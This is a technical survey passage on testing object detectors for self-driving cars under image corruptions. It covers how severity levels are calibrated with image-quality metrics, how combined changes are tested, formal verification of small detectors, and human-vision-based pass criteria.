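ImageNet-C contrast covers only 4 dB from level 1 to level 5, while brightness covers more than 12. It would be wrong to conclude that the contrast levels are nearly equally hard. Reducing contrast to a factor *k* moves each pixel by (1 − *k*) times its distance from the mean, so the error is

*e* = (1 − *k*) · *σ*

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the whole image. The measured values fit this formula with a *σ* of about 61. As *k* falls from 0.4 to 0.05, the error grows from 0.6*σ* to 0.95*σ*, an increase of a little more than half. Over the same range, the contrast left for the detector shrinks to an eighth.

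Setting *k* to 0 turns the image into a uniform grey rectangle, with a PSNR of about 12.5 dB. ImageNet-C brightness at level 4 has a lower PSNR, 10.8 dB, although most objects are still visible. Matching brightness and contrast levels by PSNR would therefore pair washed-out images with blank ones. LPIPS tracks the loss of contrast better, rising from 0.17 at level 1 to 0.60 at level 5.

PSNR also does not measure the direction of a change. The two black-level faults have nearly the same PSNR at every severity level, although one lifts the shadows and the other crushes them.

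Becker and colleagues warn that the three metrics measure the size of a distortion, not how hard an image is for a detector. An image restoration program could improve a metric without improving detection, and could even make detection worse.

The metrics help interpret the finding that colour changes are the most harmful camera faults. In Becker and colleagues' version, damage to the colour space conversion, the step that translates the sensor's colours into standard ones, ranges from 19.7 dB at the mildest level to 8.9 dB at the strongest. Even the mildest level changes pixels more than the strongest level of the focus-motor fault, at 21.7 dB. Stronger settings could therefore account for part of the apparent harm from colour changes. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because the bad-pixel and memory faults reach similar values, 9.1 and 7.1 dB, without being colour changes in the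 same sense.

### Four detectors on COCO-Degradation

Becker and colleagues built COCO-Degradation to see how severity affects detection. It applies 59 operations (19 from the ImageNet-C family, 24 from ARNIQA and 16 camera faults) to all 5,000 COCO validation images at five severity levels, producing 1,475,000 altered images. They ran the medium versions of YOLOv9, YOLOv10 and YOLO11 and the large version of RT-DETR on these images.

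The trends were similar for all four detectors. At the same level number, the ImageNet-C operations generally lowered mAP more than ARNIQA's distortions did. Becker and colleagues attribute this to the different purposes of the two sets, since ImageNet-C is meant to disrupt recognition while ARNIQA covers differences in quality that people notice. Many of ARNIQA's levels are also weaker as measured by PSNR, which probably explains part of the difference. Some camera faults made the detectors fail abruptly, whereas performance declined gradually under most other operations.

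Three YOLO models and a transformer showed the same pattern, so it is less likely to be a quirk of one architecture. Becker and colleagues did not set out to rank the four models, and SSD or Faster R-CNN might behave differently. The tests kept every detection scoring at least 0.001, so a uniform fall in confidence would barely change the results.

### Building a better scale

One remedy is to check the severity levels before testing any detector. *AegisBench* (2026), a test of detectors that search for missing people in aerial photographs, uses a measurable property for each corruption and requires its average to move in one direction from level to level. Eight of the nine corruptions passed directly. The gamma fault would have failed such a check on PSNR. The AegisBench check used only 20 images and applies to their average, so the order can still be reversed in a single photograph. The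 benchmark also scales blur widths to the size of the image, because a blur with a fixed width in pixels can be mild in a large photograph and severe in a small one.

Another remedy is to set severity levels using image-quality metrics. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026), a study of image classifiers, tuned six sensor and transmission faults on 500 images per dataset. Level 1 required a PSNR near 25 dB, and level 5 required a PSNR of about 12 to 14 dB and an SSIM of 0.30 to 0.40. At level 5, the new faults were still often harsher than the ImageNet-C operations used alongside them. The study concludes that levels are comparable within one type of corruption but not between types.

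Becker and colleagues' software can instead pick the existing level closest to a desired strength. The match can be rough because there are only five levels. For example, ImageNet-C brightness at level 2 measures 16.0 dB, and its nearest ARNIQA equivalent is level 3, at 17.6 dB.

A severity level calibrated on one set of images may not carry over to another. *WiSE-OD* (2025) tested Faster R-CNN, FCOS and RetinaNet on infrared images and found that contrast changes seemed to hurt detection more than other corruptions did, apparently because infrared images already have little contrast. Measured by PSNR, the same contrast change would look milder on such images, because halving an image's standard deviation halves the error caused by a given contrast factor and raises the PSNR by 6 dB. Street scenes in fog or at dusk also have low contrast, so a level calibrated on sunny photographs could be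 much harder there than its number indicates.

A report on brightness or contrast is most useful when it gives the formula and its setting, such as "contrast factor 0.4", along with the metric values and the number of objects lost. Another tester can reproduce the change from the formula and setting, but not from a label like "level 1", which has no fixed meaning outside its own library.

### Detectors that estimate how degraded their input is

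PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS all compare an image with its clean original, which a car on the road does not have. The car's software has to determine from the current image alone whether the camera is still producing usable pictures. The detector's output does not reliably show this, because a badly degraded image may produce no detections, just as an image of an empty road would.

*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, by the same four researchers, leaves the detector unchanged and adds a small network that reads features from several of its layers. During training, the network learns to give similar codes to different photographs with the same degradation, and different codes to photographs with different degradations. The average code of clean images serves as a reference. A new image's score is 1 minus the cosine similarity between its code and the reference, so the score rises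 as the image departs from normal conditions.

They used the AUROC to test the score on COCO images with a mixture of ImageNet-C operations. The AUROC is the probability, here in per cent, that a randomly chosen degraded image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 50.

| Signal | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New score, with YOLOv10 | 88.6 | 89.8 | 97.1 |
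| New score, with RT-DETR | 83.9 | 90.4 | 97.1 |
| Distance between ARNIQA's features | 73.6 | 80.6 | 85.7 |
| Confidence of a RetinaNet variant | 52.9 | 61.5 | 77.7 |

Confidence is almost useless at level 1, while the new score already separates most images. But level 1 includes a contrast factor of 0.4, which is not mild, so this result is weaker evidence that the score would detect a slight loss of contrast. On KITTI's street images, the score reached 94.2 at level 1 and 98.5 at level 5 without further training.

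Real weather was harder. For heavy rain in BDD100K, the AUROC was only 65.0, but it rose to 88.5 when the training included artificial weather. For heavy snow in Seeing Through Fog, another driving dataset, the same change raised the AUROC only from 68.9 to 71.9. The researchers had removed ambiguous rain images, so a car would encounter more borderline cases than the test included.

To use the score, an engineer uses clean images to set an alarm threshold, which may have to be reset for a different camera. Even a threshold that only 1% of clean images exceed would cause frequent false alarms in video. Requiring several high scores in a row would remove isolated false alarms, but not those that last for seconds because a clean scene keeps producing high scores.

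An alarm also doesn't mean that the detector has failed. The researchers stress that detectors can still find objects in some degraded images and can miss objects in clean ones. A car could respond to a high score by taking another picture, adjusting the image or switching to a different model. To find out whether a high score also predicts missed objects, such as pedestrians, a tester would have to record both for every image in a sweep and check whether misses are more common when the score is high.

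## Testing combinations of changes

A photograph taken at dusk can be dark, low in contrast and blurred at once, but a sweep changes one property at a time. A detector may pass every sweep and still fail when two changes occur together.

### How two harmless changes erase an edge

Suppose a tester changes each pixel value *x* to *x′* = *ax* + *b* and clips the result to the range 0 to 255. A car with a pixel value of 120 stands in front of a road with a value of 160.

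| Change | Car | Road | Step at the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 160 | 40 |
| Multiply by 1.5 | 180 | 240 | 60 |
| Add 75 | 195 | 235 | 40 |
| Multiply by 1.5, then add 75 | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Multiply by 0.5 | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Subtract 80 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Multiply by 0.5, then subtract 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each single change leaves a visible edge, but both pairs erase it. The order also matters, because subtracting 80 before halving gives 20 and 40, so the edge remains. Two changes can also offset each other. Multiplying by 1.5 and then subtracting 80 gives 100 and 160, a clearer edge than the original.

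Changes can also combine badly without any clipping. The earlier filter has a response of 3 and a bias of −1, so its output is 2. Halving the contrast lowers the output to 0.5, and so does a blur that halves the response. Together they cut the response to 0.75. Adding the bias gives −0.25, so the output is 0.

A tester needs four results to measure how two changes interact. Suppose a detector finds 80% of pedestrians on clean images, 77% after brightening, 75% after blurring and 50% after both. If the two losses added up, recall after both changes would be 72%, so the interaction lowers recall by another 22 points.

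In *Gradient-Free Adversarial Training Against Image Corruption for Learning-based Steering*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues trained a network to steer a car using images with one change each, drawn from nine types that included blur, noise and shifts in colour and brightness. Its accuracy was 88% on test images with one change and 75% on images with all nine. Tests of single changes would therefore have overestimated its accuracy on combinations. The drop does not prove that the changes interact, because nine changes would distort an image more than one even if their effects only added up.

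### The cost of testing every combination

Ten levels each of brightness, contrast and sharpness give 1,000 combinations. On 1,000 images, that means a million detector runs, compared with 30,000 for three separate sweeps. At the speed of dpEmu's sweep, about 0.14 seconds per run, the full grid would take about 39 hours for one detector. Adding noise as a fourth property with ten levels would increase that to more than two weeks.

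*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) proposes covering arrays, which are lists of tests that include every combination of levels for any two or any three properties, but not for all properties together. For three properties with ten levels each, covering all pairs takes only 100 tests. If the levels are numbered 0 to 9, the tester can run every pair of brightness and contrast levels once and set sharpness to the last digit of their sum.

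The paper cites studies in which combinations of two to four inputs exposed more than 90% of software failures. Those studies concern ordinary programs, and the figure may or may not hold for detectors. A covering array for pairs can miss a failure that occurs only when three inputs are each at a particular level. The paper shows that scene properties can combine too. In one example, a detector's box changed size when the colours of a vehicle and a pedestrian's trousers changed, although the vehicle type and all positions stayed the same.

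### Sampling positions and contrast together

*Systematic Testing of Convolutional Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2017) tested combinations of scene and photometric settings. Its image generator places a picture of a car on a photograph of a road. The generator makes the car smaller as the car gets closer to the vanishing point, where the sides of the road appear to meet, and can then adjust the image's brightness, contrast or saturation. Because the generator places the car, the correct bounding box is known.

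In their main example, three numbers between 0 and 1 describe each image: the car's position from left to right, its distance, and the contrast. At (0, 0, 0) the car is on the left, close and in high contrast. At (1, 1, 1) it is on the right, far away and in low contrast. All possible images therefore form a cube, and the tester has to choose which points in it to test.

Random points leave gaps and clusters, so Dreossi and colleagues used Halton and lattice sequences, which spread points more evenly. They measure evenness by comparing the share of points in every box inside the cube with that box's share of the volume. If a box with 10% of the volume contains 130 of 1,000 points, the discrepancy is 0.13 − 0.10 = 0.03. Both types of sequence keep the largest discrepancy small. In one dimension, a Halton sequence starts with 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8 and 5/8, so later points fall in the gaps between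 earlier ones.

A Halton sequence tests more values of each setting than a grid of the same size. A grid of 1,000 points tests only ten contrast values, while 1,000 Halton points test 1,000 different ones. The Halton points can still miss small failure regions. A region 0.1 wide in each direction fills a thousandth of the cube, so on average only one of the 1,000 points would land in it.

Their other method searches for failures. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that expects similar settings to give similar scores, uses the results so far to predict the detector's score at an untested setting, along with the uncertainty *σ* of that prediction. The next test is the setting with the lowest value of

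*μ* − √*β* · *σ*

where *μ* is the predicted score and *β* controls how much uncertainty counts. With √*β* = 2, a setting with a predicted score of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.3 gets 0.2, while one with a score of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.05 gets 0.5. The search tries the first setting, because little is known about it and it could turn out much worse than predicted.

Dreossi and colleagues used the Halton sequence to generate 1,000 images of a Honda Civic on a country road, then ran SqueezeDet and YOLO on them. SqueezeDet generally had high confidence and accurate boxes, but it had a blind spot for cars on the right at middle distance. YOLO's confidence and IoU fell with distance, and it had a blind area on the far left.

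A test that varied only contrast and kept the car in one place would probably have missed both blind spots. The published plots show results by the car's position, not by contrast, so readers can't tell whether low contrast made the blind spots larger. The experiment also used only one car and one background. A pasted car may not match the light in the scene, and that mismatch could have caused some of the failures.

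### DeepTest and neuron coverage

*DeepTest*, the program for testing steering networks, uses the network's internal values to choose combinations. The goal is to increase neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test image activates. A neuron counts as active if its output, scaled relative to the rest of its layer, exceeds 0.2. For a convolutional filter, the program uses the filter's average output over the whole feature map.

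Tian and colleagues combined seven kinds of edit in this search: brightness, contrast, blur, shifting, scaling, shearing and rotation. They tested fog and rain effects separately. The search works as follows:

1. Take an image and apply two edits with random strengths.
2. If the result activates neurons that no earlier image activated, keep it and put both edits on a list to try again soon.
3. Add the new image to the pile of images to edit, so that it can receive further edits.
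4. After a set number of failed attempts, move on to another image.

They ran the search on 100 photographs and compared it with applying each edit separately, at ten strengths, to the same photographs. The three networks, Chauffeur, Epoch and Rambo, had placed well in a steering competition run by the online school Udacity. The table gives neuron coverage in per cent for Epoch and for the convolutional parts of Chauffeur and Rambo.

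| Network | Original images | Single edits | Guided combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur | 46 | 75 | 88 |
| Epoch | 25 | 41 | 51 |
| Rambo, part 1 | 44 | 57 | 64 |
| Rambo, part 2 | 30 | 58 | 70 |
| Rambo, part 3 | 97 | 97 | 98 |

The search generated between 221 and 864 images per network, compared with 7,000 for the single edits, and still reached higher coverage. But the search both combined edits and used coverage to choose them, so this comparison doesn't separate the two effects. Random pairs of edits might have done as well.

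Judging each output by how far it strayed from the human driver's steering angle, *DeepTest* reported 6,339 errors.

| Edit | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 97 | 32 | 15 |
| Contrast | 31 | 12 | 0 |
| Blur | 3 | 27 | 11 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 |
| Guided combinations | 89 | 65 | 666 |

Nearly two thirds of the errors came from the Rambo network in fog, so the total is a poor measure of how the other networks performed. Tian and colleagues checked the reported errors by eye and judged 130 of them, about 2%, to be false alarms.

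Guided combinations produced 820 errors, while all the single edits together produced 330. This difference doesn't show that combinations are more dangerous, because Tian and colleagues left out single edits that greatly raised a network's average error but did not filter the combinations this way.

The evidence that coverage leads to errors is also weak. Coverage correlated strongly with the steering angle in Epoch (0.78), but only weakly in Chauffeur and Rambo (about −0.1). Contrast edits raised the median coverage of an image in Epoch by 179% and caused 12 errors, while blur raised it by 21% and caused 27. The filtering may explain part of that difference.

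### Doubts about neuron coverage

In *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022), Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner tested whether neuron coverage helps with an actual detector. They trained YOLOv3 on crowd photographs and edited other photographs with random combinations of brightness, contrast, colour and sharpness, each with a factor between 0 and 1. They then applied further filters, small shifts, mirroring and scaling. An automatic check rejected images that had changed too much to be recognisable.

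An edited image counted as a bug if its mAP was at most 60% of the original's, or 30% in a stricter version. In some runs, the edited image also had to have higher neuron coverage than the original. The detector was then retrained with the bugs added to its training data. The table shows the average improvement over the original detector, in per cent.

| Test images | Coverage required | Coverage ignored |
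|---|---|---|
| Clean | 26.3 | 25.9 |
| 15 benchmark corruptions (mPC) | 36.7 | 39.3 |
| Adversarial attack | 60.3 | 63.5 |

Detectors retrained with a requirement for higher coverage performed almost the same on clean images as those retrained without it, and slightly worse on the other images. Only two detectors were retrained without the requirement, against eight with it, so the small deficits may be due to chance, but there is no sign of a benefit.

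The gains are harder to interpret because the retraining data included photographs that the original detector had never seen, and extra photographs alone could improve it. Retraining with randomly edited images, whether or not they caused a failure, would have shown how much finding bugs contributed to the gains.

The original detector's results suggest why neuron coverage is a poor guide. The benchmark corruptions lowered its mAP from 43.5 to 25.3 and also slightly lowered its coverage, from 64.8% to 63.7% at the lowest activation threshold. Loss of contrast can reduce a filter's output to zero, so an image in which a pedestrian is hidden may activate fewer neurons than the original image. A search for higher coverage would tend to discard such an image. Averaging over a feature map is also a problem, because one missing pedestrian barely changes the average.

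Pavlitskaya and colleagues also describe earlier criticism of neuron coverage, based on image classifiers. In one study, Harel-Canada and colleagues found that taking coverage into account led to fewer useful test inputs. A search guided by the detector's confidence, like the Gaussian process, therefore seems better than neuron coverage for choosing combinations of photometric changes.

### Proving that no setting in a range fails

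Even a fine sweep leaves some settings untested. Formal verification covers them by proving a statement about every setting in a range, such as "for any brightness increase between 0 and 40, the box keeps an IoU of at least 0.5 with the runway."

The simplest method passes intervals through the network. For a layer that computes *z* = *wx* + *c*, a positive weight maps the lower end of *x* to the lower end of *z*, and a negative weight swaps the ends. The earlier filter subtracts a pixel of 60 from its neighbour of 120. If brightness adds anything from 0 to 40, the pixels lie in the intervals 60 to 100 and 120 to 160. The method then gives bounds of 120 − 100 = 20 and 160 − 60 = 100 for the response.

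The true response is 60 at every brightness. The calculated range is too wide because the method does not account for both pixels rising together. With a bias of −30, the range becomes −10 to 70, and after ReLU it is 0 to 70, so the method cannot rule out that the edge disappears. Such errors grow from layer to layer.

More precise methods store each pixel as a function of the brightness change *b*. The two pixels become 60 + *b* and 120 + *b*, so their difference is exactly 60. ReLU bends at zero, so when its input range includes zero, these methods enclose the function between two straight lines. According to *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), plain intervals are fastest but give the loosest bounds, DeepPoly carries such lines through the network in one pass, and α-CROWN also adjusts their slopes, which takes longer but gives tighter bounds.

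Brightness is easy to add to a network as one extra input. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) does this and checks ranges of brightness and pixel noise together. Contrast is harder to add because it multiplies the image by a factor. Most verification tools accept only linear operations, so the tester has to fix either the image or the factor.

For a fixed photograph, however, *ax* + *b* is linear in *a* and *b*, so a tool could in principle check a whole rectangle of combinations. It could also handle clipping, because limiting *z* to between 0 and 255 equals ReLU(*z*) − ReLU(*z* − 255). An attempted proof over that rectangle would have found the pairs that erased the edge between the car and the road.

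### How large a detector can a proof cover?

In *Verification for Object Detection*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) proved such statements for a small network that places one box around a runway. The network has three convolutional layers and takes images of 256 by 256 pixels. Their method first computes a range for each edge of the box, then finds the lowest IoU these ranges allow.

Suppose the true box is 100 by 100 pixels and each edge of the detected box may be off by up to 10 pixels. The lowest possible IoU is 0.64, which occurs when the detected box is 80 by 80 pixels. Plain interval arithmetic gives a lower value, 6,400/(10,000 + 14,400 − 6,400) = 0.36, because it combines the smallest possible overlap, 6,400 pixels, with the largest possible box, 14,400 pixels, even though no single box can have both. Cohen and colleagues compute the exact minimum, so they can prove an IoU of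 at least 0.5 in cases like this one, where plain interval arithmetic cannot.

The tests used 40 synthetic images of one airport in clear weather. The table gives the percentage of images for which the proof succeeded. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as assumed here, 0.004 is about one grey level out of 255. The paper's contrast formula would turn the image nearly black if taken literally, so its contrast values probably mean changes of 1% to 3%.

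| Change | Smallest range | Middle range | Largest range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness: up to 1, 1.5 or 2 grey levels | 94.4 | 86.1 | 66.7 |
| Contrast: up to 1%, 2% or 3% | 82.5 | 58.8 | 38.1 |

These ranges are tiny compared with the changes in ImageNet-C, whose mildest brightness level adds 25.5 grey levels, over twelve times the largest range here. Where the proof failed, the network may still be safe, because the bounds may be too loose. No proof succeeded with plain intervals in the first step.

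The network also outputs only four coordinates, with no classes and no removal of duplicate boxes. The proof therefore does not cover confidence falling below a threshold, which is how detectors lose many objects. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) verifies a network that locates key points on an object instead of outputting boxes, and its success rates were similar for brightness, contrast and partial occlusion.

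*LipSSD* (2026) concludes that formal verification is not yet applicable to large detectors, though it mentions a proof for a modified YOLOv2 that finds runways in crops of 128 by 128 pixels. For a YOLO network with images of 640 by 640 pixels, even basic bounds may need more than 5,000 gigabytes of memory, according to *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Chi and colleagues, 2026). By comparison, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 256 gigabytes of main memory for the largest machine available to the competing tools.

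Liu, Chi and colleagues therefore accept a weaker guarantee. They run an unmodified YOLO on random changes to an image, estimate a region that contains nearly all the outputs, and check whether duplicate removal would keep a correct box for every output in that region. This gives a statement such as "with 99.9% confidence, at least 99% of the changes are safe." Their formula for estimating the region requires about 2,440 samples for those two figures. Their experiments use small changes to individual pixels, but the sampling would work equally well for random pairs of brightness and contrast changes.

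### What a sample, a search and a proof support

If we test a detector on one photograph of a pedestrian over a rectangle of settings for *a* and *b*, the strength of the conclusion depends on the method and its outcome.

| Method and outcome | What the tester can say |
|---|---|
| 1,000 random settings, no failure | With 95% confidence, fewer than 0.3% of settings in the rectangle cause a failure |
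| Search, one failure | The detector fails at this setting |
| Search, no failure | The search found nothing, and a failure may still exist |
| Proof succeeds | No setting in the rectangle causes a failure |
| Proof does not succeed | A failure may exist, or the bounds may be too loose |

The 0.3% figure is based on the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 tests, which is 0.997 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.05. This calculation assumes independent random settings, so it does not apply directly to Halton points, which cover the rectangle more evenly but are not independent. Testers also cannot estimate a failure rate from a search, because it is designed to find bad settings. If 40 of 100 tests in a search fail, the true share of failing settings could still be far below 1%.

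Ladner and colleagues point out that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic in their proofs, but networks run with rounded numbers, so a result very close to the limit can change on real hardware. It is practical to search for failures first, because a single failure makes a proof over the same range impossible, and to attempt a proof only if the search finds none and the network is small enough.

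These statements describe one photograph, and the percentages are shares of the rectangle, not of driving time. Real changes tend to occur together, as in fog or at dusk, so uniform random settings include many pairs that a camera would rarely produce. For an estimate that applies to driving, a tester should measure brightness, contrast and blur together in recorded frames and draw the test settings from those combinations.

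## Deciding what counts as a pass

Every detector misses a car in a completely black image, so a test needs a limit on how far the image may change. It also needs a criterion for the output, such as the largest acceptable drop in the number of pedestrians detected. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, derive both from human vision. Under their rule, a change that doesn't impair people's judgement of an image shouldn't impair the system's either.

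### Asking people

To find out which changes people tolerate, Hu and colleagues altered photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, in eight ways, including brightness, contrast, defocus blur and noise. They made 1,000 pairs of original and altered photographs for each kind of change and recruited about 2,000 people online. A participant saw a photograph for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then chose between "car" and "not car". Five people judged each image, giving 80,000 answers in total, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph.

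Hu and colleagues then sorted the pairs by the strength of the visible change and compared people's accuracy at each strength with their accuracy on the originals. The human-tolerated range ends where accuracy drops by a statistically significant amount.

This limit depends partly on the size of the experiment. Participants gave 5,000 answers on altered images for each kind of change. If these fall evenly into 20 intervals and people are right 95% of the time, a drop of less than about 2 points in one interval is not significant. Having more participants would make smaller drops detectable and could give a narrower range.

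### Measuring the visible change

Hu and colleagues measure strength with two image-quality metrics, because the same brightness setting can ruin a bright photograph and improve a dark one. VSNR estimates whether a person can see the change at all. VIF (visual information fidelity) estimates how much of the original's visible information survives. The visual change Δv is 0 if VSNR rates the change as invisible or if VIF is above 1, which indicates an improvement. Otherwise it is

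Δv = 1 − VIF

VIF splits an image into bands of coarser and finer detail. For one band, with no added noise, it is

VIF = log(1 + *g*²*S*)/log(1 + *S*)

where *S* is the strength of the detail relative to the noise in human vision, and *g* is the factor by which the change multiplies the detail. The table uses *S* = 100 and leaves out clipping.

| Change | *g* | VIF | Δv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 40 to every pixel | 1 | 1 | 0 |
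| Multiply by 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.17 | 0 |
| Contrast 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Contrast 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.85 |

Brightening therefore counts as a change only once it clips pixels, and it affects a filter with balanced weights in much the same way. The same loss of contrast has a greater effect on fainter detail. With *S* = 4, halving the contrast gives a Δv of 0.57 instead of 0.29. A weakness of the definition is that strong sharpening also makes *g* larger than 1, so its Δv could be 0 even if the fringes confuse a detector.

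A metric alone is a poor substitute for human participants. An earlier paper by Hu and colleagues, *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, used VSNR to find the limit for one street image and classed Gaussian noise with a variance of up to 0.067 as invisible. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that variance corresponds to a standard deviation of 66 grey levels, over three times that of the mildest noise in ImageNet-C, and most people would see it at once.

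### The limits

For each kind of change, the experiment gives an accuracy limit, up to which people are as accurate as on the original images, and a consistency limit, up to which they give the same answers as on the originals. Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment for four changes on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs.

| Change | ImageNet, accuracy | ImageNet, consistency | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-10, consistency |
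|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | | |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | | |

People tolerate a lot. They could still recognise cars in blurred photographs that had lost nearly all their visual information by this measure.

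The two contrast limits for ImageNet, Δv of 0.77 and 0.28, are far apart. In the one-band example, they correspond to contrast factors of about 0.14 and 0.52. People's answers may have started to change early, with new mistakes and new correct answers cancelling out. The gap could also be due to chance, because the baseline for consistency comes from only 50 pairs, the 5% with the smallest change. On CIFAR-10 the order is reversed, which also points to chance.

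Hu and colleagues checked the limits by recomputing the accuracy curves from random subsets with 60% of the images. The confidence intervals overlapped those for the full set, but this is weak support because each subset is part of the full set. Hu and colleagues warn that the limits do not carry over to other kinds of images, so a carmaker would have to repeat the experiment on street images from its own camera.

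### Correctness preserved and prediction preserved

The first requirement, correctness-preservation, compares the system's performance *m* on altered and original images, where *t* is the accuracy limit:

*m*(altered images with Δv ≤ *t*) ≥ *m*(original images)

For a classifier, *m* is accuracy, and for a detector it could be AP. This requires labels.

Prediction-preservation needs no labels. It uses the share *s* of altered images that get the same output as their originals, where *u* is the consistency limit and *ε* is a very small change:

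*s*(Δv ≤ *u*) ≥ *s*(Δv ≤ *ε*)

Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with three photographs and six brightened copies. The classifier ResNet50 correctly labels one of the three originals and two of the six copies, so its accuracy stays at 33% and it meets the first requirement. It keeps its answer on all three mildly brightened copies but changes it on one of the other three, so it fails the second. A classifier that calls every car a boat, before and after the change, meets both requirements.

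### Thirteen classifiers

None of the 13 image classifiers met either requirement with 95% confidence. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the best and worst classifiers lost within the human-tolerated range.

| Images and change | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, contrast | 0.8 | 8.0 |
| CIFAR-10, brightness | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| ImageNet, brightness | 0.1 | 0.4 |
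| ImageNet, defocus blur | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet, Gaussian noise | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The losses on ImageNet are tiny, but a classifier passes only if its loss plus 1.645 standard deviations is zero or less. Under noise, ResNet50 lost 0.45 points with a standard deviation of 0.61, which gives 1.45, so it failed. With the same standard deviation, a classifier that the noise didn't affect would get 1.0 and fail too. To pass, ResNet50 would have to be a full point more accurate on noisy images than on the originals, which is impossible because it already scores 99.5% on the originals. A usable rule needs to allow some loss, for example by requiring that the loss is below 2 points with 95% confidence, which ResNet50 would meet.

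Accuracy may also hide serious failures. Cars are one of ten equally common classes in CIFAR-10, so a classifier that never recognised a car could still score 90% on the full test set. The worst classifier scored 91.3% under contrast changes. If the test images had the same mix of classes, it could have missed most of the cars. Measuring recall on cars alone would show whether it did.

ImageNet-C's brightness changes go beyond the limit of what people tolerated, while its noise, defocus blur and frost stay within it. A model that fails at the highest brightness level may therefore still do as well as people, and one that passes at the highest blur level may do worse. Checking consistency changed some rankings. Under JPEG compression, one CIFAR-10 classifier ranked second of seven by loss of accuracy but last by loss of consistency.

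### From classifiers to detectors

Hu and colleagues assumed in 2022 that their method would also work for object detection and left this for later experiments. Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2023), in *DecompoVision*, carried out some of them. They split detection into finding an object's location and naming the object there, and set a time limit for people on each task. Precision splits in the same way:

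precision of detection = precision of location × precision of class, given the location

If 90% of a detector's boxes are in the right place and 80% of those have the right class, its precision is 72%. Precision stays stable if both percentages do, but it would also be 72% if 80% of the boxes were in the right place and 90% of those had the right class.

The reported results cover two detectors that find people in PASCAL VOC photographs. A score of 1 means a detector fully meets the requirement.

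| | R101-C4-3x | R101-DC5-3x |
|---|---|---|
| AP | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Location requirement | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Class requirement | 0.84 | 0.73 |

Of two detectors with the same AP, one may place boxes poorly while the other places them well but gets more classes wrong. For a vehicle, the second may be the better choice, because a well-placed box with the wrong class can still make the car brake.

The method extends to detectors, but there is little evidence that it works for driving. PASCAL VOC shows everyday scenes, and precision does not count missed objects. If haze makes a detector report only the nearest pedestrian, its precision can stay at 100%. A driving test would also need a similar requirement for recall.

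### Where human vision is the wrong limit

Human tolerance is an attractive standard because roads, signs and headlights are designed for human eyes, but the participants had only a fifth of a second to decide whether a photograph showed a car. A driver can watch a dim shape move for several seconds, so the measured range could be too narrow for that situation. The driver may also have to notice a pedestrian who fills only a few dozen pixels in a camera image, and for that the range could be much too wide.

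People may also tolerate image changes that hardly matter on the road. A car's camera may never compress its images as heavily as the JPEG limit allows, so a detector's failure at that limit is weak evidence of how it would perform while driving. Hu and colleagues sampled settings evenly from each range but acknowledge that real conditions are not evenly distributed. Heavy snow, for example, matters less for cars in the tropics.

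The standard may be too low at night. If people can't see a pedestrian in dark clothes beyond the headlights, a system that misses the same pedestrian passes, even though the pedestrian is in just as much danger. Sensitive sensors, infrared cameras and radar can detect things that people can't, so it is reasonable to require more. The experiment also doesn't measure human night vision, because looking at a darkened photograph on a bright screen is different from looking at a dark road. A better approach is to treat the human limit as a minimum and also require whatever the vehicle needs to stop in time.

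Δv can set the limit of a test. Like PSNR and SSIM, though, it doesn't show how hard an image is for a detector, so the tester still has to count the detector's errors within that limit.

### Comparing outputs without labels

Labels are expensive, and a fleet of cars records far more images than anyone can annotate. The simplest criterion that needs no labels compares the output on each changed image with the output on the clean image. In their earlier paper, Hu and colleagues state this criterion for detectors: after a change that leaves objects in place, the detector should still find every object it found before and no new ones.

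In a test of YOLOv4 on a street image, adding noise with a variance of 0.001 made the detector label a road sign as a traffic light and detect a car it had missed in the original. Both changes count as violations, although detecting the car was an improvement. Without labels, the tester cannot tell the improvement from the error.

*Cumulative Consensus Score* (Manoharan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) alters each image in several mild ways, finds the greatest overlap between the boxes in each pair of versions, and averages the results. *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (Yoo, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) uses the many candidate boxes that a detector produces before it removes duplicates.

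Stable boxes can be good evidence of accuracy. *Bounding Box Stability against* (2024) estimates a detector's mAP from the stability of its boxes. For vehicles, the typical error was 2.25 percentage points, at least 2.21 points lower than for estimates based on confidence. The method needs no labels for the new images, but it does need labelled datasets to establish how stability relates to mAP.

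A detector that always misses the same cyclist, or always mistakes the same poster for a pedestrian, is perfectly stable by all these criteria, as it is by the consistency score for video frames.

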